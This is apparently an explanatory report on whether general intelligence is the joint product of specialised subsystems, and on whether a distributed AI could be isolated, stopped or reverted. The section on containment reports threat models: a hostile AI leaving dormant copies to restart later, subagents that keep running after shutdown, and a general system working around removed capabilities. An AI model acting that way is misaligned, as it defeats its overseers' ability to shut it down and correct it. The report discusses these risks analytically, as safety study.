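# Is general intelligence the joint product of specialised subsystems, and could an AI built that way be contained?

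## The question and the ideas it depends on

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many unrelated kinds of task. Some researchers hold that it is a single capacity that a person or a machine applies to everything. Others hold that many specialised subsystems produce it together, a view that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set out in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. If engineers built a generally capable AI out of many subsystems, could people still cut it off from the outside world, switch it off, or go back to managing without it?

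An airline is a familiar example of the many-parts idea. No single employee can fly the aircraft, overhaul the engines, set the fares and draw up the crew rosters, yet the airline does all of this every day. The comparison is limited because every pilot and mechanic already has general intelligence. The harder claim is that parts without general intelligence could together form a whole that has it.

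### General intelligence and its possible parts

The general intelligence of an AI is usually judged by comparison with a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility, meaning the breadth of what it can do, and in proficiency, meaning how well it does each thing. A chess program is highly proficient but has almost no versatility. The paper deliberately uses one educated adult as the standard, rather than the pooled expertise of all educated adults. That choice matters for collectives, because an airline or a large group of AI programs may be able to do more kinds of things than any one person while every member falls short of the human standard.

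Success on many different tests can also mislead, because a system's makers might have prepared it for each one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that adding more tests of particular skills still measures only those skills. Testers want to know how the system handles tasks it has not seen. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that tests should measure how fast a system adapts to something new. Even a reader who doubts this can accept that novelty matters. General intelligence, then, is competence across many unrelated kinds of task, including some the system has never met.

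A subsystem, or component, is a part of a larger system that does an identifiable job. The airline's engine workshop is one. A domain-specific subsystem serves a single subject matter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* illustrates this view with Franz Joseph Gall, an early nineteenth-century anatomist who believed that the mind had one faculty for music and another for mathematics. A domain-general subsystem serves many unrelated kinds of task, as the airline's payroll office serves every department. Memory might be domain-general, if the same memory holds tunes and theorems.

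"Module" is a harder word, because authors use it more or less strictly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it a strict sense in 1983, listing nine features that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses. The most important is encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its inputs and its own store of information, not information held elsewhere in the mind. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point opposite ways, and the lines still look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense but reasoning was not.

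Later theorists, among them Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, argued that even reasoning and planning are modular, but they used a looser notion of a module than Fodor's. *Modularity in cognition* defends this looser usage, which centres on functional specialisation: a part is a module because it does a particular job. The two camps therefore partly mean different things by "module". Evidence that reasoning relies on specialised parts supports the looser claim, but it counts against Fodor only if those parts are also encapsulated. This report uses the broad sense, in which a module is a subsystem specialised for one kind of task and at least partly independent of the others. How independent it is has to be determined from evidence in each case.

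The airline's ability to keep a timetable is an emergent property, meaning one that a whole has because of how its parts interact and that no part has alone. Emergence in this modest sense isn't mysterious, since a patient observer could explain the timetable by describing what each department does and what passes between them.

Some philosophers have meant much more by "emergence". In 1925, C. D. Broad held that the characteristic properties of certain wholes could not be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* divides current accounts into weak ones, which are compatible with the thesis that physical facts determine everything, and strong ones, on which the whole typically has fundamentally new powers. Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) defends both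 kinds of emergence as possible and argues that strongly emergent free will exists.

The claim that general intelligence is a joint product needs only the modest sense. Someone who accepts it can still expect to explain the whole from the parts and their connections, though the explanation may be long and hard to find. A new ability can also surprise a system's builders and still have an ordinary explanation.

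### Where the components of an AI can be

An AI's components can sit within one trained model, within one product, or across systems that different people run. Arguments about "distributed" AI often switch between these cases, even though what is true of one may not be true of another.

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons because they are loosely modelled on brain cells. Each neuron passes numbers to others through connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. A component inside one model is therefore a group of neurons that does an identifiable job. Engineers may not have planned it, and researchers have to look for it. The whole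 model is still a single file of numbers that its developer can copy, run or delete.

Components inside one product are easier to identify because its developers put them there deliberately. A chatbot may combine a model with a search engine, a calculator and a filter that blocks harmful answers. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, observed that the best results were increasingly coming from such combinations rather than from a model alone. A well-known example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that sent each question to one of the two. Smaller versions of both models took over when a user reached the usage limit. OpenAI also announced that it planned to merge these abilities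 into a single model, so the number of components in a product can fall as well as rise without users noticing much change.

Systems on a network usually involve AI agents. An AI agent is an AI that plans how to reach a goal, adapts its plans over many steps with little or no human oversight, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents. This definition comes from the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

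Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe how four agents might write a financial report. An orchestrator divides up the work, a second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to find the trends. The orchestrator then assembles the summary. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think general capability might first appear in a network of this kind, and call the result patchwork AGI.

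If one company runs all four agents on its own computers, they are components of a product. They are separate systems if four companies in four countries run them and the agents find and hire one another over the internet, even though the work is identical. The difference is who has the authority and the means to turn each agent off.

The levels also nest. An agent on a network is usually a product in its own right, with a neural network inside it, and that network may or may not contain specialised groups of neurons. Specialisation and distribution can therefore occur separately. A model with sharply specialised parts may sit in a single data centre, while a thousand identical copies of one model may run all over the world with no division of labour. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a collective may well be copies of one underlying model. The question about intelligence is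 mainly about whether the parts differ in what they do, so answering it does not yet answer the question about control, which is largely about where the parts are and who runs them.

### Lesions, ablations and double dissociation

One way to find out whether a system has specialised parts is to break some of it and see what stops working. A lesion is damage to part of a brain, for example from a stroke. An ablation is the deliberate disabling of part of an artificial network, often by setting the output of chosen neurons to zero.

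In an invented case, a language model correctly answers 90 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems and translates 90 per cent of a set of French sentences. Researchers suspect that one group of neurons, A, handles arithmetic and another, B, handles translation. They disable each group in turn, restoring the model in between, and then disable an equal number of neurons picked at random.

| Neurons disabled | Arithmetic correct | Translations correct |
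|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Group A | 35% | 88% |
| Group B | 89% | 40% |
| Random neurons | 87% | 86% |

The result for group A proves less on its own than it seems to, because arithmetic might simply be more fragile and fail first when anything goes wrong. The result for group B rules out that explanation, because disabling B ruined translation but left arithmetic almost untouched. Researchers call the combined pattern a double dissociation, meaning that disabling A harms one task and spares the other, while disabling B does the reverse. The comparison with random neurons addresses the separate possibility that losing any group of that size would have done the same harm.

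*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compares disabling selected neurons with disabling the same number at random. The study selected 5,228 neurons that seemed to matter for grammar, about 1.1 per cent of the 458,752 in the part of the model it examined. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the model's predicted next word 41.2 per cent of the time on average, against about 3.6 per cent for neurons chosen at random. That is good evidence that the selected neurons matter for grammar, but showing that they matter only for grammar would require a second ability that survived the damage. The choice of what to disable also needs care. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spread its ablations proportionally across the model's layers, so that the effect could not be attributed to damage in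 a single layer.

In people, the textbook example of a double dissociation concerns speech. Damage to Broca's area, near the front of the brain, impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs comprehension. The same reasoning can be applied where there is no injury. *Dissociations between developmental dyslexias and attention deficits* reports 28 people who had dyslexia but normal attention and 27 who had an attention deficit but read normally, and concludes that neither problem underlies the other.

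Researchers disagree about how much a double dissociation proves. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, point out that damage to one part of a complex system can disrupt a function that doesn't reside in that part, just as removing a fuse can silence a radio. They add that patients often regain some of what they lost, and that lesions seldom remove one ability and leave all others intact. More awkwardly, *Systemic neuropsychology* recounts that researchers have also obtained double dissociations in artificial networks that have no separate modules in any strong sense. It is therefore safe to conclude from a double dissociation only that two abilities rely on at least partly different components. Deciding whether those components are modules takes further evidence about how they exchange information.

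Ablation has one clear advantage over studying brain damage. A brain reorganises itself after injury. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* lists this among the drawbacks of reasoning from lesions. A neural network with fixed weights stays as the researchers left it, and they can reverse the ablation and try again.

### Isolating, stopping and reverting

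Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, and being able to stop it. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses it only for halting an incident already under way, and treats removing the threat and recovering afterwards as separate steps. The broad sense is more useful here, as long as three tasks are kept separate.

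Suppose the airline hands its crew rosters to an AI system. Isolating the system means restricting its connections while it keeps running, so that it can read the flight schedule but cannot reach the payroll, the booking system or the open internet. Isolation can also be partial. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents get outside data only through checked gateways, and that a person approve their outputs before these have any real-world effect.

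Stopping the system means ending its operation and keeping it ended. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control to include losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Keeping a system stopped can be harder than shutting it down. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on other devices, ready to restart once people relax their emergency measures. A similar difficulty arises without any hostility when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, because it cannot recall them.

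Reverting means going back to an earlier system, or to none, after an AI has come into use. The airline can switch off its rostering system in a minute, but if it dismissed its human planners five years ago, it may have no crews in the right cities the next morning. Gruetzemacher classes this as a type of accidental loss of control, in which people become so dependent on AI that they lose the skills to manage without it or can no longer agree to turn it off. Reverting can also succeed when stopping fails. For example, the airline could return to human planners while a copy of the software keeps running somewhere else.

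Each task involves different work depending on where the components are. Stopping part of a single model means disabling some of its neurons, and stopping part of a product means disconnecting a tool or model that the company installed. Stopping components spread across separate systems may mean persuading or compelling many operators to act, perhaps in several countries.

People who consider this last case tend to start from one of two opposed intuitions. One is that a distributed system has no single off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raised an early version of this worry, that an AI might create subagents, such as copies of itself on other machines, which would keep running after its operators shut down the original. The other intuition is that a distributed system has many places where it can be inspected and interrupted, because its components have to exchange messages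 to work together, and a person could monitor or cut any channel between them.

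## Philosophical arguments for many parts and for one general capacity

Jerry Fodor held that perception and language are modular, but he assigned general reasoning to unspecialised "central systems". Philosophers who argue that the mind is made of many specialised parts mostly accept his account of perception and dispute his account of reasoning. The parts they discuss are inside one mind, and the closest AI equivalent is groups of neurons inside one model.

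### Fodor's argument that reasoning is not modular

Fodor's nine marks of a module describe something close to a reflex. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them, a module takes a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or sentences, and runs whether or not the person wants it to. For example, nobody who knows English can hear spoken English as mere noise. A module finishes within about half a second, and its intermediate steps are closed to introspection, so a listener understands a sentence without being aware of how the sounds became a meaning. Its output is fairly simple, so vision may identify a dog but not a proton. It has its own brain tissue, its own pattern of breakdown and its own timetable of development in childhood. The remaining mark is encapsulation, which means that a module has access to very little of the information held elsewhere in the mind. Encapsulation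 helps to explain several of the other marks. A module finishes quickly because it has little information to search, and it runs regardless of the person's wishes because it has no access to them.

Fodor argued that reasoning cannot work like this:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Anything a person knows might bear on a belief, and how well the evidence supports it depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes.
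3. An encapsulated system cannot take all of that into account.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore central systems are not modules.

Fodor modelled reasoning on science. A fact about plants could bear on a theory about stars if someone found the connection, and astronomers prefer a theory partly because it is simple and leaves most of what they already accept in place. Nobody can judge these qualities from the theory alone. Fodor concluded that psychology would struggle to explain reasoning, because researchers make progress when a system has parts that behave in isolation much as they behave in place, and he thought reasoning had none. If he was right, disabling pieces of a reasoning system one at a time would reveal little about how it reasons.

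Even his claim about perception has critics. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, which counts against the idea that vision uses only its own information. Other evidence against it has held up less well. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be further away than people who had thrown a light one, which suggested that effort had changed what they saw. When researchers later told people to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared.

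Carruthers objects in *Moderately massive modularity* that science is a bad model for the reasoning one person does in a few seconds, because scientists work in groups, over years, with written records and critics. The objection is fair, but Fodor's argument still works with the weaker premise that ordinary people also connect unrelated subjects.

Carruthers discusses a case of this kind that two critics of modularity, Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny, had used. Max's confederate claims to have withdrawn money from their London bank today. Max might doubt him because it is a public holiday there, because of a blackout across the city, or because someone saw the man in New York at lunchtime. Carruthers explains in steps how an encapsulated system could judge whether the man is lying. A module for understanding other people contains the rule that people generally know whether they have just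 done something important. Applying the rule raises the question of whether the man withdrew the money. Another system supplies the answer that he did not, because the banks were closed. The module takes that answer as a new input and outputs the conclusion that he is lying, without ever searching Max's general knowledge.

An encapsulated module could still receive information on any subject, because encapsulation limits only its database, not its inputs. *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (Sperber, 2001) illustrates the difference with a device that recognises words, whose inputs are speech sounds and whose database is a dictionary. Carruthers therefore has a good answer to the claim that a judgment drawing on the whole mind must happen in one unencapsulated place, but he still needs to explain how the question reaches the right system and how the answer gets back.

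### Two arguments for massive modularity

Massive modularity is the thesis that modules also do the reasoning, planning and deciding. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed modules as small as a single concept and called his thesis extremist.

One argument for it is that a general reasoner would face too many possibilities. Carruthers, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, gives it in roughly this form:

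1. The mind works by computation.
2. Computations that draw on everything a person believes are intractable, meaning that they would take impossibly long.
3. Therefore the mind consists wholly or largely of modules.

The worry arises because someone with only 50 beliefs who tested every combination of them for relevance would have more than a thousand trillion to test.

But a general reasoner doesn't have to test them all. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that a process can have access to all its information and still be tractable, as long as it doesn't use all of it each time. A reader in a large library, for example, can look in the catalogue instead of reading every book. The argument therefore rules out exhaustive search, but not a general reasoner with good shortcuts.

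Carruthers also dismissed the main alternative in AI, a single large network with no separately stored facts or rules, because such networks had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. Large language models have removed that objection. They answer questions on chemistry and law, though nobody designed a module for either subject. Modules may still have formed inside them during training, but it takes experiments to find out.

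The second argument concerns how evolution builds things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Carruthers's version, which in simplified form runs:

1. Biological systems evolve by small additions and changes.
2. A complex system can evolve this way only if its parts can change separately.
3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. Therefore the human mind is probably modular throughout.

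Carruthers supports this by comparing the mind with the body. The heart and the liver are separate organs with different functions, so he argues that estimating numbers and understanding other people should have separate mechanisms too. He expects the design to be messy, since two modules may share components that once did something else, just as a penguin's flipper is a converted wing.

The argument's weak point is the claim that parts must be able to change separately. An animal cannot easily evolve a third lung without other changes, because the genes and growth processes behind paired lungs also shape the rest of a two-sided body. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that a modular mind is not necessarily the best design, and that the best design need not be the one that evolved. The body also has multi-purpose parts, such as the hand, which can grip, climb, throw and signal. Evolution might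 equally have produced a few general problem-solvers and a large stock of specialised knowledge for them to use, an alternative that Samuels defended.

Defenders of massive modularity have responded to such objections by weakening the thesis. In a 2006 book, Carruthers no longer required a module to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense, to deal with only one subject or to have its own brain tissue. He mainly kept the requirements that a module can fail separately and that the rest of the mind has no access to its inner workings. Robert Wilson's *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink* (2008) takes its title from an advertisement for a non-alcoholic drink, to mock modules with most of the modularity removed. The philosophers Woodward and Cowie complain that researchers switch between definitions and treat evidence for modules in one sense as evidence for modules in another. They are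 right, because separate failure, which Carruthers counts in favour of his modules, is not evidence of encapsulation.

### How a problem reaches the right module

Fodor objects to the idea of a mind made entirely of modules because something has to decide which module handles each event. Suppose one module deals with social bargains and another with moving objects. A neighbour hands over a ladder and asks for help with a fence next week. Before the bargaining module can begin, something has to identify the event as a bargain and not just as a ladder changing hands. Whatever does this must examine events of every kind, so it is not specialised, and the mind is not modular throughout.

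The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett replied that modules could select their own inputs. In his model, perceptual systems put their results into a shared workspace, and each module responds only to information that fits it, much as an enzyme acts only on molecules of the right shape.

Sperber answers that modules compete for limited resources. He gives the example of waking up to see a wet street. People would usually infer that it has rained, but someone who remembers that the street is washed on the first of every month, and that today is the first, will not assume so. No supervising component has to search for the memory of the street washing, because seeing the wet street and being aware of the date together make it prominent enough to get the resources it needs. Carruthers uses the same idea to explain how Max's questions and answers get to where they are needed. He calls the result a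 "virtual executive", since the process looks managed although no component manages it. Sperber admits that his account is speculative.

These replies do show that no component has to understand every problem. *On the input problem for massive modularity* similarly concludes that Fodor found no contradiction in the idea of a wholly modular mind, and that getting information to the right place is a practical problem for every theory. A single general reasoner also has to select what to think about.

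These replies still leave a need for domain-general machinery. Barrett's workspace holds information on every subject, and Sperber's competition operates across all subjects. AI engineers face much the same choice. They can use a router, as GPT-5 did, so that one component examines every question. They could instead build a network of AI agents that each pick out suitable tasks, but the network would still need a common place to post the tasks.

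Combining information is harder than routing it, because people think thoughts that mix several subjects, and a module for one subject cannot assemble them. Carruthers proposes that language assembles them. Grammar lets a speaker join "the corner with the long wall on the left" and "the corner near the red wall" into one description, and silently rehearsing the sentence makes it available to the other modules again.

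His best evidence comes from experiments on disorientation. Researchers showed rats where food was in a rectangular enclosure, disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and in the diagonally opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls, even when a strong scent or a pattern on one wall distinguished the two. Children under about six make the same mistake even when one wall is brightly coloured. Adults use the colour, but cannot while repeating speech aloud as they hear it, which occupies the language system. Repeating a complicated rhythm does not have the same effect.

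That result covers only one task and two kinds of information. It is far from showing that language joins thoughts on every subject, and other philosophers doubt that it does. Even on Carruthers's account, one of the specialised subsystems does domain-general work, which is why he calls his position only "moderately" massive modularity.

### Minsky's agents and Simon's watchmakers

Marvin Minsky took an engineer's approach to the same problem in *The Society of Mind*. He wanted to explain intelligence in terms of unintelligent parts, which he called agents. These are much simpler than today's AI agents, and a single one may only close a hand.

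One of Minsky's examples is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder is in charge of making towers, but it only switches on three other agents. Begin picks a spot for the tower, Add puts another block on top, and End checks whether the tower is high enough. Add works by switching on Find, Get and Put, which depend on simpler agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Minsky pointed out that Builder can make a tower together with all the agents below it, but on its own it is just a few switches and contains no knowledge of towers.

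Minsky proposed that a prolonged conflict between agents weakens the agent above them, reducing the need for a manager to decide when to switch activities. For example, Builder and its rival Wrecker, which knocks towers down, both come under an agent for playing with blocks. If they remain deadlocked, the play agent weakens and another activity, such as eating or sleeping, takes over.

Builder is a clear example of an emergent property, because the ability to make towers comes from how the agents are arranged and not from any one agent. But making towers is a narrow skill, and Minsky specified every agent by hand. A generally intelligent system has to handle tasks that nobody has prepared agents for. Minsky made suggestions about learning elsewhere in the book, but nobody has built a general intelligence from them.

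Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of AI, gave a reason to expect complex things to have parts within parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep telephoning. Each watch has 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current one.

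If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, the chance that Tempus adds 1,000 parts without a call is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. The chance that Hora adds ten parts without a call is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Simon calculated that Hora would be about 4,000 times as productive. According to study questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch noticed that his method was wrong, though his answer was out by only a factor of two.

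The correct average number of attempts needed to add n parts in a row without a call is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01. That is about 2.3 million attempts for one of Tempus's watches. Hora needs about 10.6 attempts per assembly, or some 1,170 for all 111. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as productive, which supports Simon's point just as well.

Systems with this structure tend to be what Simon called nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in a few hours but take days to even out across the building. A prediction about one room over the next hour or two can therefore ignore the other rooms, while a prediction over a week needs only their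 average temperatures. Near-decomposability comes in degrees that researchers can measure, which makes it more useful than a yes-or-no definition of a module.

Simon's watchmaker parable supports less than people sometimes infer from it. Hora's units are stable but not specialised, and the argument depends on unfinished work falling apart. A neural network whose training stops halfway keeps what it has learned. Simon's reasoning therefore does not guarantee that a trained AI model will be nearly decomposable.

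### Interdependent subsystems or a single algorithm

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), who later became known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, described intelligence as a "supersystem" of subsystems that depend on one another. Such a mind often could not carry on after losing a part, although near-decomposability suggests that a system could. Many of the subsystems specialise in internal jobs rather than outside subjects. Yudkowsky compared them to the heart, which is not an organ for hunting but supplies the whole body with oxygen. An animal that loses its heart dies rather than becoming a slightly worse hunter.

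This differs from the Swiss Army knife picture. A memory system may be highly specialised, because it only stores and retrieves information, and also domain-general, because it serves every kind of thinking. Someone who believes the mind has many specialised parts can therefore also believe that some of them are domain-general.

Yudkowsky argued against what he called physics envy, the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. He thought this hope had led AI researchers to try one idea after another as the key to intelligence and to discard each when it failed. Part of that criticism now looks wrong, since neural networks trained by one general method have become much more capable than any hand-designed collection of subsystems. He could still be right that the resulting mind would consist of many specialised subsystems, because a simple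 training method can produce a very complicated network.

Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argued that general intelligence is one algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. The main analogy is with Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A calculator without this ability does not gain it by running faster. On this view, general intelligence is a way of planning that can use any new concept as soon as the system has formed it. For example, someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could hear the rules, think for an hour and realise that the centre is a good square to take, without having played a game.

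Ruthenis accepted that minds also contain specialised parts, and described language models as huge trees of them. For example, a model that learns that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can add 3 to it, because it already has a procedure for variables and only has to fill in the name. Ruthenis granted that enough such procedures might eventually cover everything, but argued that getting there that way could be extremely inefficient.

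The disagreement matters for control. If an AI's abilities are separate modules, its developers might be able to disable the one for deception and keep the one for engineering. Ruthenis expected a generally intelligent system to work around whatever they had removed.

One reader thought, in a reply, that the analogy supported the opposite conclusion. Even some extremely simple systems are Turing complete, but they are not good at anything until somebody finds useful programs for them to run. Many animals might likewise have the general algorithm, and people might be ahead because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge. The reader also observed that one ability after another, from strategic games to language, had seemed to need a general core until engineers managed without one. Ruthenis answered that language and culture are impossible without the algorithm, and suggested that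 further progress would take mathematics and experiments.

Turing completeness shows that some abilities are all or nothing, but not that general intelligence is one of them. Ruthenis's evidence that language models lacked the algorithm included the absence of any scientific breakthroughs. That was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds. A defender of the theory could now say either that the models have acquired the algorithm or that their discoveries did not require it. Ruthenis had already conceded that a weak general intelligence would be very hard to distinguish from a large stock of specialised skills. While that remains true, the theory makes few testable predictions.

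### Whether human experts pass the test

*Large Language Models and Emergence*, a 2025 paper by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, proposes a different standard, which separates intelligence from new capabilities. When language models grew from 6 billion to 175 billion weights, their accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 1 to 80 per cent, which counts as a new capability. An intelligent system, in their view, does "more with less" by compressing what it knows into a few ideas and applying them to other subjects by analogy. Their example is the inverse-square law, under which the strength of gravity, electric force or sound falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. A vast collection of separate calculators would not meet this standard, because it would only do "more with more".

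Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks that most human thought would fail this test. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) begins with experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that converge along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In one experiment, which presented the story as part of a memory task, 3 of 15 people found the solution, and perhaps only one of them noticed the connection unprompted. In another, 35 to 43 per cent succeeded without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved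 the problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent found a complete or partial solution in another.

Kilov then turns to experts. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator, although previous use of that simulator did. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of the advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Good bridge players had more trouble than weaker ones adapting to arbitrary rule changes. Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess, but a month later he only drew 3–3 with him when both used computers to calculate tactics.

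Kilov argues that if such narrow skills count as intelligence in people, they should also count in machines. An AI made up of millions of specialists, one for diseases of the retina, another for supply chains and another for legal documents, would then be a general intelligence, which he calls an archipelago of experts. The specialists could be groups of neurons in one model, tools in one product or separate systems on a network.

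He concedes that people can learn to apply abstract ideas across subjects, that some experts do so, and that the inverse-square law is a real example of what Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell admire. He also recognises that he must explain why expertise looks so flexible if it is so narrow. He suggests that experts have met so many variations that few situations are new to them.

Even so, his evidence is weaker than his argument requires. Fifteen people is a small group, and the experiments with hints count against his view. People who missed the analogy had trouble noticing that the story was relevant, but they could use it after a single sentence of instruction. A collection of separate calculators would not behave that way. The findings about experts show that a trained skill stays narrow, but the same person could have trained as a surgeon, a chess player or an accountant. That ability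 to acquire new skills is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. An archipelago would need some way to form new islands and to send each problem to the right one, which raises Fodor's question about traffic again.

### Against a single scale

Kilov and his opponents disagree about what it takes to be intelligent at all. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Since there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them, any overall score is arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 on one model of intelligence and very differently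 on another, equally plausible one. People do badly on many possible tests, such as sensing electric fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", better than people at some things and worse at others, with mistakes that no person would make. An image classifier might take a strawberry for a toy poodle, for example. Such mistakes don't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the wide abilities that a person with that score might have.

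The fact that minds can be better at some tasks than others is a good argument against ranking every possible mind on a single scale. It is a weaker argument against ranking similar minds, because a single score loses little information when abilities rise and fall together. It also doesn't show that minds consist of many parts, since one general learning mechanism would perform unevenly too if it had practised some tasks much more than others.

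### What argument alone cannot settle

Some of the disagreement is about words. The psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argue that the two sides talk past each other because they define "module" differently. Jonathan Egeland replies that many people on both sides care about the same real question about the mind, namely whether its mechanisms are specific to one subject.

He is right that settling the definition would leave that question open. In *Nativist Models of the Mind*, Cuffaro defends massive modularity but accepts that neither side has a conclusive argument. Sperber can show that a mind without a central reasoner is possible, and Samuels can show that a general reasoner need not be overwhelmed by possibilities, but neither can show by argument which kind of mind people have, or what has formed inside a particular AI model.

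People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but this doesn't establish that they have a single general capacity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same pattern could arise from many specialised modules that share some of their components.

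## Evidence from test scores of people and AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have long treated this as evidence for a single general ability. More recently, researchers have found the same pattern in the scores of AI models. In both cases, the components at issue are inside a single person's mind or a single AI model.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

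The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. At a preparatory school for boys, he compared exam results in classics, French, English and mathematics with the smallest difference in pitch that each boy could hear. He expressed each link as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises as the other falls. Among the 22 boys who were learning music, the four subjects correlated with one another at 0.71 on average, and pitch discrimination correlated with them at 0.57. Oddly, pitch discrimination correlated less strongly with musical talent, at 0.40.

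Spearman thought that raw correlations understated such links, because inaccurate measurement hides part of any real relationship. He corrected for this by dividing the correlation between two things by √(a × b), where a and b are the correlations between repeated measurements of each. To test the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same list of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected figure was 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands.

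At a village school, the same correction raised the correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination from 0.38 to about 1. Spearman concluded that all such abilities depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The estimate was rough, because the sample was only 24 children and his formula gives 1.02, when a true correlation cannot exceed 1. As the phrase in brackets shows, even his original statement allowed for more than one underlying function.

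When scores on a set of tests all correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reviews a century of research that has found this pattern in many populations and with many tests. Hardly anyone now disputes that it exists, but psychologists still disagree about what causes it.

### How researchers extract a first factor

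Suppose 100 people take ten tests. A researcher rescales each test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible without correlating with the first, and so on. Each component's weights are an eigenvector of the table of correlations between the tests, and the share of variance it explains is its eigenvalue divided by the number of tests.

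The calculation is simple when every pair of tests has the same positive correlation. With k tests that all correlate at r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, their first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46 per cent, of the variance in standardised scores. Krakauer puts the usual figure for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent.

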